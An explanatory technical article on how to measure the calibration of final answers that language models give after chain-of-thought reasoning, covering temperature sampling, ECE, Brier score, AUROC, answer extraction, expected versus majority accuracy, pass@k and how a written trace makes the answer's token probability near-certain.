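# Calibration of final answers reached after chain-of-thought reasoning

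## How a model reasons to an answer, and how its confidence is scored

A language model that reasons before answering writes out its working, called a trace or chain of thought, and then gives a short final answer. On a second try, the same model can write a different trace and reach a different answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. For a reasoning model, confidence is scored on whether the final answer is right, regardless of the steps that led to it, so a correct answer counts as right even if the working is muddled.

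### From next-token probabilities to a final answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, write the step as

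$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_\theta(x,\, y_{1:t-1})}{T}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{1:t-1}$ the tokens so far, $f_\theta$ the logits and $T$ the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose only two tokens are in play and the first has a logit higher by 1. At $T=1$ the first token has probability 0.73. Halving the temperature raises that to 0.88, and doubling it lowers it to 0.62. At $T=0$ the rule becomes "always take the top token", or greedy decoding.

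A model samples each token based on the tokens before it, so one early choice can affect the rest of the trace. This is the main reason two runs on the same question can differ. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,024 traces at each of several temperatures from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a competition problem about counting the zeros of a trigonometric function. Two traces solved it at temperature 0.7, and none did at 0.9.

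Each question thus has its own probability of success, which depends on both the model and its settings. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this probability directly for four models, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature 0, with no other source of randomness, it is either 0 or 1. On some questions it starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises, while on others it starts at 0, rises to a peak and then falls. A model may therefore sometimes correctly answer a question under sampling that it always gets wrong under greedy decoding, so a confidence figure means little without the temperature it refers to.

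Randomness from outside the model can also change its output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0, which produced 80 distinct texts. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The cause was server load, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together. This changes the order of the additions and hence the rounding, and a tiny numerical difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

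An arithmetic question shows what the final answer is. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that later studies of calibration use heavily. In one of them, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. A model's response might run:

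> In May Natalia sold half of 48, which is 24 clips. Adding the 48 from April gives 48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72.

Everything before the last sentence is the trace, and the final answer is 72. Another sample from the same model might stop at 24, the figure for May alone. A marking program compares each final answer with the reference, 72, and ignores the trace.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

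Findings about calibration depend heavily on how developers trained the model, and the Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI contains each of the main types. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) start from Olmo 3 Base, a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token of text. From it they make Olmo 3 Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that follows requests and replies directly, and Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning-trained model that writes a long trace before its answer. An instruction-tuned model can also reason at length, but usually only when the prompt asks for it.

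The Think model goes through supervised training on example traces, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model samples responses to a problem, an automatic check marks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Reasoning-trained models differ from the rest in that training taught them to write a long trace by default. RLVR does not separate the two groups, because the Instruct model receives it as well.

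### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The standard definition predates language models of this kind. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The definition applies to groups of answers, so one wrong answer at confidence 0.8 is not evidence of miscalibration.

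A reliability diagram shows how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare an old five-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

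Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked several language models to state their confidence in their answers to GSM8K problems. The stated values clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five. Accuracy in each bin was much lower, so the points on a reliability diagram fall near the right-hand edge, far below the diagonal. Newer models vary. On the four-option questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 stays close to the diagonal, while the curve for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is nearly flat, meaning its high-confidence answers were right about as often as its low-confidence ones. The plotted points don't show how many answers are in each bin, so a large deviation from the diagonal may reflect only a few answers.

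### Putting numbers on it: ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, for $n$ answers in all. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance of the bins from the diagonal, weighted by how many answers each bin $B_m$ holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

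Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

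Take ten invented answers, six of them right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

With one bin per row, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. In the first row, the squared errors are 0.01 for each of the three right answers and 0.81 for the wrong one, for a total of 0.84. The total for all three rows is 2.52, and dividing by the 10 answers gives a Brier score of 0.252. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence and 0.5 if the two are tied. The scores add up to 15, so the AUROC is 15/24 = 0.625.

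The ECE depends on the bins. With all ten answers in a single bin, it is 0.12, the gap between average confidence (0.72) and accuracy (0.60). In that bin, the underconfidence at 0.4 cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Papers also choose bins differently. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equally many predictions in each. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

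A worse problem is that a useless predictor can score perfectly on calibration. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out that a model which reports its average accuracy as its confidence for every example appears well calibrated but gives no information about which answers are likely to be wrong. A predictor can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking every correct answer above every wrong one while giving confidence values far from its actual accuracy. The example below applies both predictors to the same ten answers.

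| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the invented example | 0.160 | 0.252 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.386 | 0.384 | 1 |
| Each bin's confidence replaced by its share right | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |

The constant predictor beats the original on the Brier score as well as on ECE, even though the Brier score is meant to reward both calibration and the ability to rank answers. A constant predictor set to the accuracy $a$ scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 here. The original's modest ability to rank answers lowers its score by 0.015 from there, but its miscalibration adds 0.027, so it ends up worse. The predictor in the last row of the table keeps the original's ranking and corrects its confidence values, which gives it the best Brier score of the four.

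The same formula shows why a Brier score is hard to interpret without the accuracy. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always says 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the baseline that *ConfidenceBench* uses. That score is better than every row above, even though it reflects no knowledge. The most accurate model also doesn't necessarily have the best Brier score. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103.

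*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) treats the tension between high AUROC and low ECE as a core challenge for reasoning models. Developers rarely publish these figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results.

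### Where the confidence number comes from

The formulas accept any number between 0 and 1, and researchers get that number in three main ways. Token probability is the probability the network assigns to the answer's tokens. Agreement between samples is the share of sampled responses that end on the same answer. Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its response. For example, *ConfidenceBench* prompts the model for a whole number from 0 to 100 alongside its answer.

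Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated on the same questions where its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which confidence signal was measured.

### Extracting and marking the final answer

All of this assumes that each answer is already labeled "right" or "wrong". A program usually assigns the label by finding the final answer in the response, putting it into a standard form and comparing it with the reference. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows that errors in finding the answer can greatly change the measured accuracy. Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B responses to 1,319 GSM8K problems under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave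 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs gave 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

The last-number rule did best there, but it does not generalise well. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) rejects it for MATH, a harder benchmark, because a digit in the trace can match the reference answer by chance and be marked correct. It instead takes the last boxed expression, normalises it, and compares it with the reference answer numerically if possible, or otherwise checks by algebra whether their difference is zero. A response may also contain no answer to extract. When Verma ran the same model in its reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, every response hit the limit while still in the trace, and accuracy was 8.4%.

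Normalisation converts answers that differ only in appearance to the same form before comparing them. The marking routine in *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university-level competition problems, converts "0.5", "1/2" and the typeset fraction to one string. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and found that four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one common configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Wrongly accepted answers were rarer, though one checker with a loose numerical tolerance accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000.

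Errors in marking answers distort measured calibration. If a model's answers at confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time, but the checker rejects one in ten correct answers, measured accuracy drops to 81% and the model wrongly appears overconfident.

Counting sampled answers also goes wrong when the same answer is written in different ways. Suppose ten sampled responses end with "1/2" four times, "0.5" three times and "2" three times. The most common answer has a share of 0.4 when raw strings are counted, but 0.7 after normalisation merges "1/2" and "0.5". Token probabilities are split too, since "Washington" and "George Washington" each get part of the probability that belongs to one answer. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by giving lettered options, so that each possible answer was a single token.

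## Three different probabilities that an answer is right

Even with perfect marking, a confidence of 0.7 can refer to three different events. Imagine a user who asks a model a question, reads the response, then samples 20 more responses and keeps the most common answer. Before the first response arrives, the user can ask how likely the model is to get this question right. After reading it, the user can ask how likely this particular answer is to be right, and after the vote, how likely the winning answer is to be right. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace and $a$ for the final answer, the three probabilities are:

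- Expected accuracy, $P(\text{correct}\mid x)$: the probability that a freshly sampled response to the question is right. It depends on the question, the model and the sampling settings, but not on any particular response.
- Response-level probability, $P(\text{correct}\mid x,z,a)$: the probability that one particular answer is right, given the trace that led to it.
- Majority accuracy: the probability that the most common answer among $N$ sampled responses is right. It changes with $N$.

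None of the three probabilities measures whether the working is sound. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, use "false positive" for a right answer that follows flawed steps, such as a skipped derivation or a misapplied theorem. In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model finds $x=-5$ where the true value is 5, but still answers correctly because the question asks for $|x|$. Such cases can be common. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each reasoning step against a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had fallen back on memorised facts that happened to fit, and sometimes it corrected itself later. All these answers count as right under all three probabilities.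 The probability that both the answer and the working are right is a different number, which can't be higher than the probability that the answer is right.

### The probability of ending on an answer

A fourth quantity looks like a probability of being right but isn't one. The marginal answer probability is the chance that the model ends on a given answer, whichever trace it writes. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write it as a sum over traces:

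$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,z)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes trace $z$, and $p(a\mid x,z)$ is the one-trace probability, which the model gives to the answer once that trace is in its context. The sum is therefore an average of one-trace probabilities, weighted by how likely each trace is. A single response provides only one term of the sum. There are too many possible traces to list, so in practice the average is taken over a sample of them. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that the probability the model gives an answer with no trace is a different quantity, so asking the model to answer without reasoning can't replace sampling.

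The marginal of an answer is the probability that the model ends on it, whether or not it is right. If a question has one right answer $a^*$, the model's expected accuracy is that answer's marginal, $p(a^*\mid x)$. If a model ends on the same wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer's marginal is 0.9, but the model's expected accuracy is at most 0.1. Sampling can estimate the marginal of every answer, but identifying which one is the expected accuracy requires knowing the right answer.

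### An example with ten traces

Suppose a model has ten equally likely traces for a question. After six of them it gives the answer 42 a probability of 0.98, and after the other four it gives 42 only 0.01. The marginal probability of 42 is

$$0.6\times 0.98+0.4\times 0.01=0.592.$$

A user who sees only one trace will not see a probability close to this. In each of the six, the model gives the answer a probability of 0.98, and in each of the four it is almost certain of a different answer.

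The law of total variance shows where the uncertainty sits. Let $Y$ be 1 if a response ends on 42 and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid z)]}_{\text{within traces}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid z])}_{\text{between traces}}$$

The total variance is 0.592 × 0.408 = 0.2415. The variance within traces is 0.6 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0157, or about 6.5% of the total, and the other 93.5% is between traces. Redrawing the answer from the same trace almost never changes it, but writing a new trace often does. The one-trace probability reflects only the variance within traces, because the trace has usually settled the answer by the time the model reaches it.

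Real models can behave much like this. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Some responses gave an answer other than the most common one for that question. On the 69 questions set aside for this test, the model's token probabilities in those responses still favoured the letter it wrote over the next-best option, typically by odds of at least 780 million to one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a milder version of this for stated confidence, which varied more across 16 different traces than across 16 ratings of one fixed solution, although those ratings also differed noticeably.

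We can now compare the model's answers with the answer key. For simplicity, we assume the only other answer it ever gives is 36, which then has a marginal probability of 0.408.

| Quantity | If 42 is right | If 36 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability of 42 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| One-trace probability of 42, after one of the six traces | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.592 | 0.408 |
| Correctness of a response that ends on 42 | 1 | 0 |
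| Majority accuracy, 5 samples | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Majority accuracy, 101 samples | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The top two rows are the same in both columns because they depend only on how the model answers. The other rows depend on the answer key. If 42 is wrong and the model gives several other answers, expected accuracy can be anything from 0 to 0.408, depending on how often it gives the correct one.

The probabilities in the fourth row are 1 and 0 because a given answer is either right or wrong once the key is fixed. Values in between arise because whoever assigns the confidence doesn't have the key and must treat similar-looking cases alike. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states the general rule that a prediction is calibrated exactly when it equals the expected outcome given some set of information.

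### What a vote changes

Taking more samples pushes a majority vote's accuracy on a question towards 1 if the model's most likely answer is right and towards 0 if it is wrong. This can take many samples. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, calculate that with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the right answer's lead over the runner-up, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of samples.

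This makes expected accuracy a poor substitute for majority accuracy on hard questions. In Bahuguna's experiment, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen, because accuracy on a few questions improved a lot. The Qwen figure is stronger evidence because Llama's single-sample accuracy was 0.273, barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

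The agreement rate, the share of samples that end on the most common answer, is an obvious measure of confidence in that answer. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), which concerns votes by annotators, explains what calibration requires when vote shares are used as confidence. Among questions where the votes split 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the leading option must be right 60% of the time and the others 20%, 10% and 10%. In the paper's invented example, the leading option has a share of 0.8 on 20 questions but is right on only 15, an accuracy of 0.75, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.05.

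An agreement rate can predict one of these probabilities better than another. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured the rank correlation of agreement over 50 samples with the share of right samples, which estimates expected accuracy, and with the correctness of the majority answer. A rank correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 means an identical ordering. For GPT-4.1 nano on GPQA Diamond, agreement correlated at 0.12 with the share of right samples, too weak to distinguish from zero, and at 0.21 with majority correctness. For GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompting, agreement correlated more strongly with the share of right samples (0.54) than with majority correctness (0.38).

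### Why confidence before and after reasoning can both be calibrated

A question may deserve a confidence of 0.6 before the model answers and 0.9 afterwards, without either number being a mistake. The two are linked by an average over all the responses the model might give:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,a\mid x}\bigl[P(\text{correct}\mid x,z,a)\bigr]=P(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

Suppose 60% of the responses to a certain kind of question look convincing and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40% look doubtful and are right 15% of the time. Expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. Someone who has seen only the question should estimate a 0.6 probability of a right answer, and someone who has also read the response should estimate 0.9 or 0.15, depending on how it looks. All three values are calibrated. The equation holds for true probabilities given the question, but an estimator that is calibrated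 only on average over a dataset can be too high on one question and too low on another.

The later estimate is more useful because it separates good responses from bad ones. Here it lowers the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.105. More generally, a theorem in *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) shows that extra information never worsens the expected score of an ideal forecast, and improves it unless the forecast stays the same.

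Models are not ideal forecasters, so they may not get the full benefit of estimating their confidence after answering. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering. In nearly all settings, confidence stated afterward was better calibrated and a better predictor of correctness, but the gains were generally modest. Finlay and colleagues train a model to give both estimates, each with its own target.

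Calibration scores alone can't show whether a confidence estimate draws on the response itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated and separates the two groups of questions well, but it doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. Their experiments showed the same problem. Asking the model for a 0-or-1 verdict on its response gave the lowest ECE after rescaling, 0.005, but when one right and one wrong response to the same question were compared, it identified the right one only 52.2% of the time. The token probability of a "1" verdict had a higher ECE, 0.030, but identified the right response 62.3% of the time.

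### Response calibration and capability calibration

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, turn this distinction into two standards for judging confidence. Let $\mathcal{C}(x,\hat y)$ be 1 if response $\hat y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Response calibration is the familiar definition of calibration, applied to single responses. Capability calibration compares the confidence $s$ with expected accuracy,

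$$\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\bigl[\mathcal{C}(x,\hat y)\bigr],$$

and is perfect only if $s=\mu(x)$ on every question. This is stricter than matching frequencies within groups. A predictor that gives the dataset's average accuracy for every question satisfies the group definition but fails capability calibration unless all the questions are equally hard for the model.

Each standard has its own Brier loss over $N$ questions:

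$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{response}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(s_i-\mathcal{C}(x_i,\hat y_i)\bigr)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{capability}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\mu_i)^2$$

The main theorem is that they differ, on average over sampled responses, by the variance of correctness:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{capability}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}^{\text{response}}\bigr]-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathcal{C}(x_i,\hat y)\bigr)$$

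For one question, the expected response loss expands to $s^2-2s\mu+\mu$, because $\mathcal{C}^2=\mathcal{C}$ when $\mathcal{C}$ is 0 or 1. The capability loss expands to $s^2-2s\mu+\mu^2$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\mu-\mu^2=\mu(1-\mu)$, which is the variance of $\mathcal{C}$.

In the ten-trace example where 42 is the right answer, the variance is 0.242. A confidence of 0.592 has a capability loss of 0 and an expected response loss of 0.242. That 0.242 comes from the model's randomness, and no confidence based on the question alone can remove it. A confidence of 0.98 has a capability loss of 0.151 and an expected response loss of 0.392, again 0.242 higher.

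The theorem applies only when $s$ is the same whichever response the model gives. If the confidence depends on the response, the response loss can be lower than the variance. For example, if the confidence is 1 for every right response and 0 for every wrong one, the response loss is 0, and subtracting the variance would give a negative capability loss, which is impossible.

For confidence based only on the question, the variance is the same for every estimator, so on average the same estimator has the lowest loss under both measures. With a single response per question, however, chance can change the ranking. Yang and colleagues compared three of these estimators in 21 combinations of model and dataset, simulating the single-response labels 100,000 times. In six combinations, the estimator with the lowest response loss sometimes differed from the one with the lowest capability loss. For OpenAI's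 gpt-oss-20b on MATH, this happened in 12.3% of the simulations.

### The pass@k test

The choice of target matters more when someone wants to predict what repeated sampling will achieve. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is right. If each response is right with probability $p$, it is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.592$ and four samples, pass@k is 0.972. If $p$ is replaced with the correctness of one sampled response (1 if right, 0 if wrong), there is a 0.408 probability that the response is wrong and the formula gives 0 for every $k$.

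Yang and colleagues tested three inputs to the formula on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The first was expected accuracy, which they estimated from 100 responses per question. The second was a 0-or-1 label from a single response. The third was the estimate of expected accuracy from a probe, a small predictor they trained on the model's internal activations on the question. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted pass@k for the single label and the probe.

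| Model | Input | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Single label | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| | Probe | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single label | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| | Probe | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Single label | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| | Probe | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

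Expected accuracy had an error of at most 0.0005, because pass@k follows directly from it. The single label's error rose with $k$, because a label of 0 rules out later success, and within 64 attempts the model will solve many of the questions it fails once. The probe's error fell as $k$ grew. Only gpt-oss-20b was using long reasoning that it had been trained to produce, since Olmo-3-7B-Instruct is instruction-tuned and Qwen3-8B ran in its non-reasoning mode.

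Yang and colleagues present the single label as perfect response calibration, which overstates what the test shows. The label gives perfect knowledge of one outcome, which is more than calibration requires. A predictor that reported expected accuracy for every response would also meet their definition of response calibration, and it would predict pass@k almost exactly. The results do show that one response's correctness is a poor proxy for a success rate.

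A probe trained on the right target isn't always better than the single label either. On AIME, a harder set of competition problems, the single label beat the probe at $k=1$ and $k=4$ for Olmo and Qwen, and at $k=16$ for Qwen as well. The label comes from running the model once on the problem, whereas the probe's estimate is based only on the question. By $k=64$ the probe was ahead for all three models, but its error for Qwen was still 0.2992, against 0.4170 for the label.

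## What the answer's token probability measures after one trace

Once a language model has written a trace, it usually gives its final answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the answer is right. The trace normally contains or implies a conclusion, which the answer only repeats. The probability therefore measures how well the answer fits the trace, which is a poor indicator of whether the trace is correct. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*.

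### How the answer becomes nearly certain

In the earlier question about how many clips Natalia sold in April and May, suppose a model has just worked out that she sold 24 in May. In 70% of its samples, the next sentence adds the 48 from April, and in the other 30% it concludes "So Natalia sold 24 clips." The model might then give 72 a probability of 0.99 after the first path, or give 24 the same probability after the second. The model was uncertain only where the two paths split, well before the answer.

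The chain rule of probability separates the two stages:

$$P(z,a\mid x)=P(z\mid x)\;P(a\mid x,z)$$

The answer's token probability after one trace is only the second factor, so it doesn't reflect the 70/30 split, which is in the first. Multiplying the two factors gives the probability of the whole response, which isn't a usable confidence. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* that this probability shrinks as the response gets longer, mostly because of tokens that affect only the wording. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), which records answer-token probabilities in debates between models, warns against reading them as the model's uncertainty before it reasoned.

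In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when the answer settles in three text models. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of its top token. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, that probability was mostly near either its starting level, with no trace, or its final level. The largest jump from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. It came after 13–23% of the trace's tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Many of the later sentences hedged or rechecked the result, but the probability never fell below the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

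The later sentences also had less influence on the answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers after the jump on competition problems, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they cut the trace at the jump and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in only 61% of runs.

These results describe successful reasoning, because the study kept only traces that raised the right answer's probability by at least 0.5. Wrong answers can settle early too. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the multiple-choice errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option was ahead by the middle of the trace and stayed ahead to the end. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five text models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer, although a model can drop that answer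 and return to it later.

The answer's probability depends on the content of the trace, not just on having a long text before the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested this by replacing each answer's trace with traces of similar length from other questions. On average, every model gave the original answer a lower probability after the swap. Part of the drop may come from the new traces pointing towards other answers, rather than from the loss of the original trace.

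### Why good next-token calibration does not prevent it

A base model can be well calibrated as a predictor of human text, so that tokens it gives a probability of 0.99 come next 99% of the time, and still be extremely overconfident about answers. When a person's worked solution ends "48 + 24 = 72. The answer is", the next token is almost always 72, and when a mistaken solution to the same problem ends "So Natalia sold 24 clips. The answer is", it is almost always 24. A model that assigns 0.99 to each of these tokens predicts the text correctly, and more training on the same objective would not lower either probability.

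The difference between how likely an answer is to follow a solution and how likely it is to be correct may hardly matter on human text. If 99% of the worked solutions in the training data are correct, the answer that follows a solution is nearly always correct too. But the model's own solutions might be right only 60% of the time, and it learned to predict what follows a solution by training on text from more reliable authors.

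Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this problem with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both are true of the expert. If the model now has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is, it picks at random and then predicts the prize with certainty:

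$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12$$

Here $a$ is the choice of box, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the model made the choice itself, so the choice carries no information about where the prize is. The model wrongly treats its own guess as the expert's choice. Ortega and colleagues show that treating the model's own outputs as such interventions gives the correct prediction.

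The analogy fits best when a trace asserts something the model has guessed, such as a date. It fits less well for arithmetic, where the question already contains everything needed to find the answer. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the model's observations already identify the task. The simpler explanation is enough for arithmetic. The model was trained to predict the next token, and a wrong solution is usually followed by a wrong answer.

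### What reasoning did to confidence in vision-language models

Welch and colleagues measured the effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran four instruction-tuned models (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters) with and without a prompt to reason first. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which is trained to reason. The questions came from MathVista (mathematics with figures), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level problems shown as images), OK-VQA (questions about pictures that need outside knowledge) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (recognising pet breeds). Oxford-IIIT Pet served as a control because reasoning should help little with recognising breeds.

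The study compared seven confidence signals. Sequence probability is the product of the answer tokens' probabilities, and when the model has reasoned, it is the one-trace probability. Perplexity adjusts sequence probability for the answer's length, and mean token entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are, on average, across the answer tokens. Two other signals average the log probabilities of ten sampled answers, one with a length adjustment and one without. The last two are the agreement rate over ten samples and the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

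The main score was the prediction rejection ratio. Imagine discarding answers one at a time, least confident first, and plotting the error rate as more answers go. A random order gives a baseline curve, and a perfect order, which discards every wrong answer first, gives the best possible curve. The ratio compares how far each curve departs from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\text{area between the signal's curve and the random baseline}}{\text{area between the perfect curve and the random baseline}}$$

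A ratio of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0 means it is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse than random. The ratio depends only on the order of the answers, so it measures discrimination, not calibration. Accuracy also has little effect on it, which makes it useful for comparing a model before and after reasoning.

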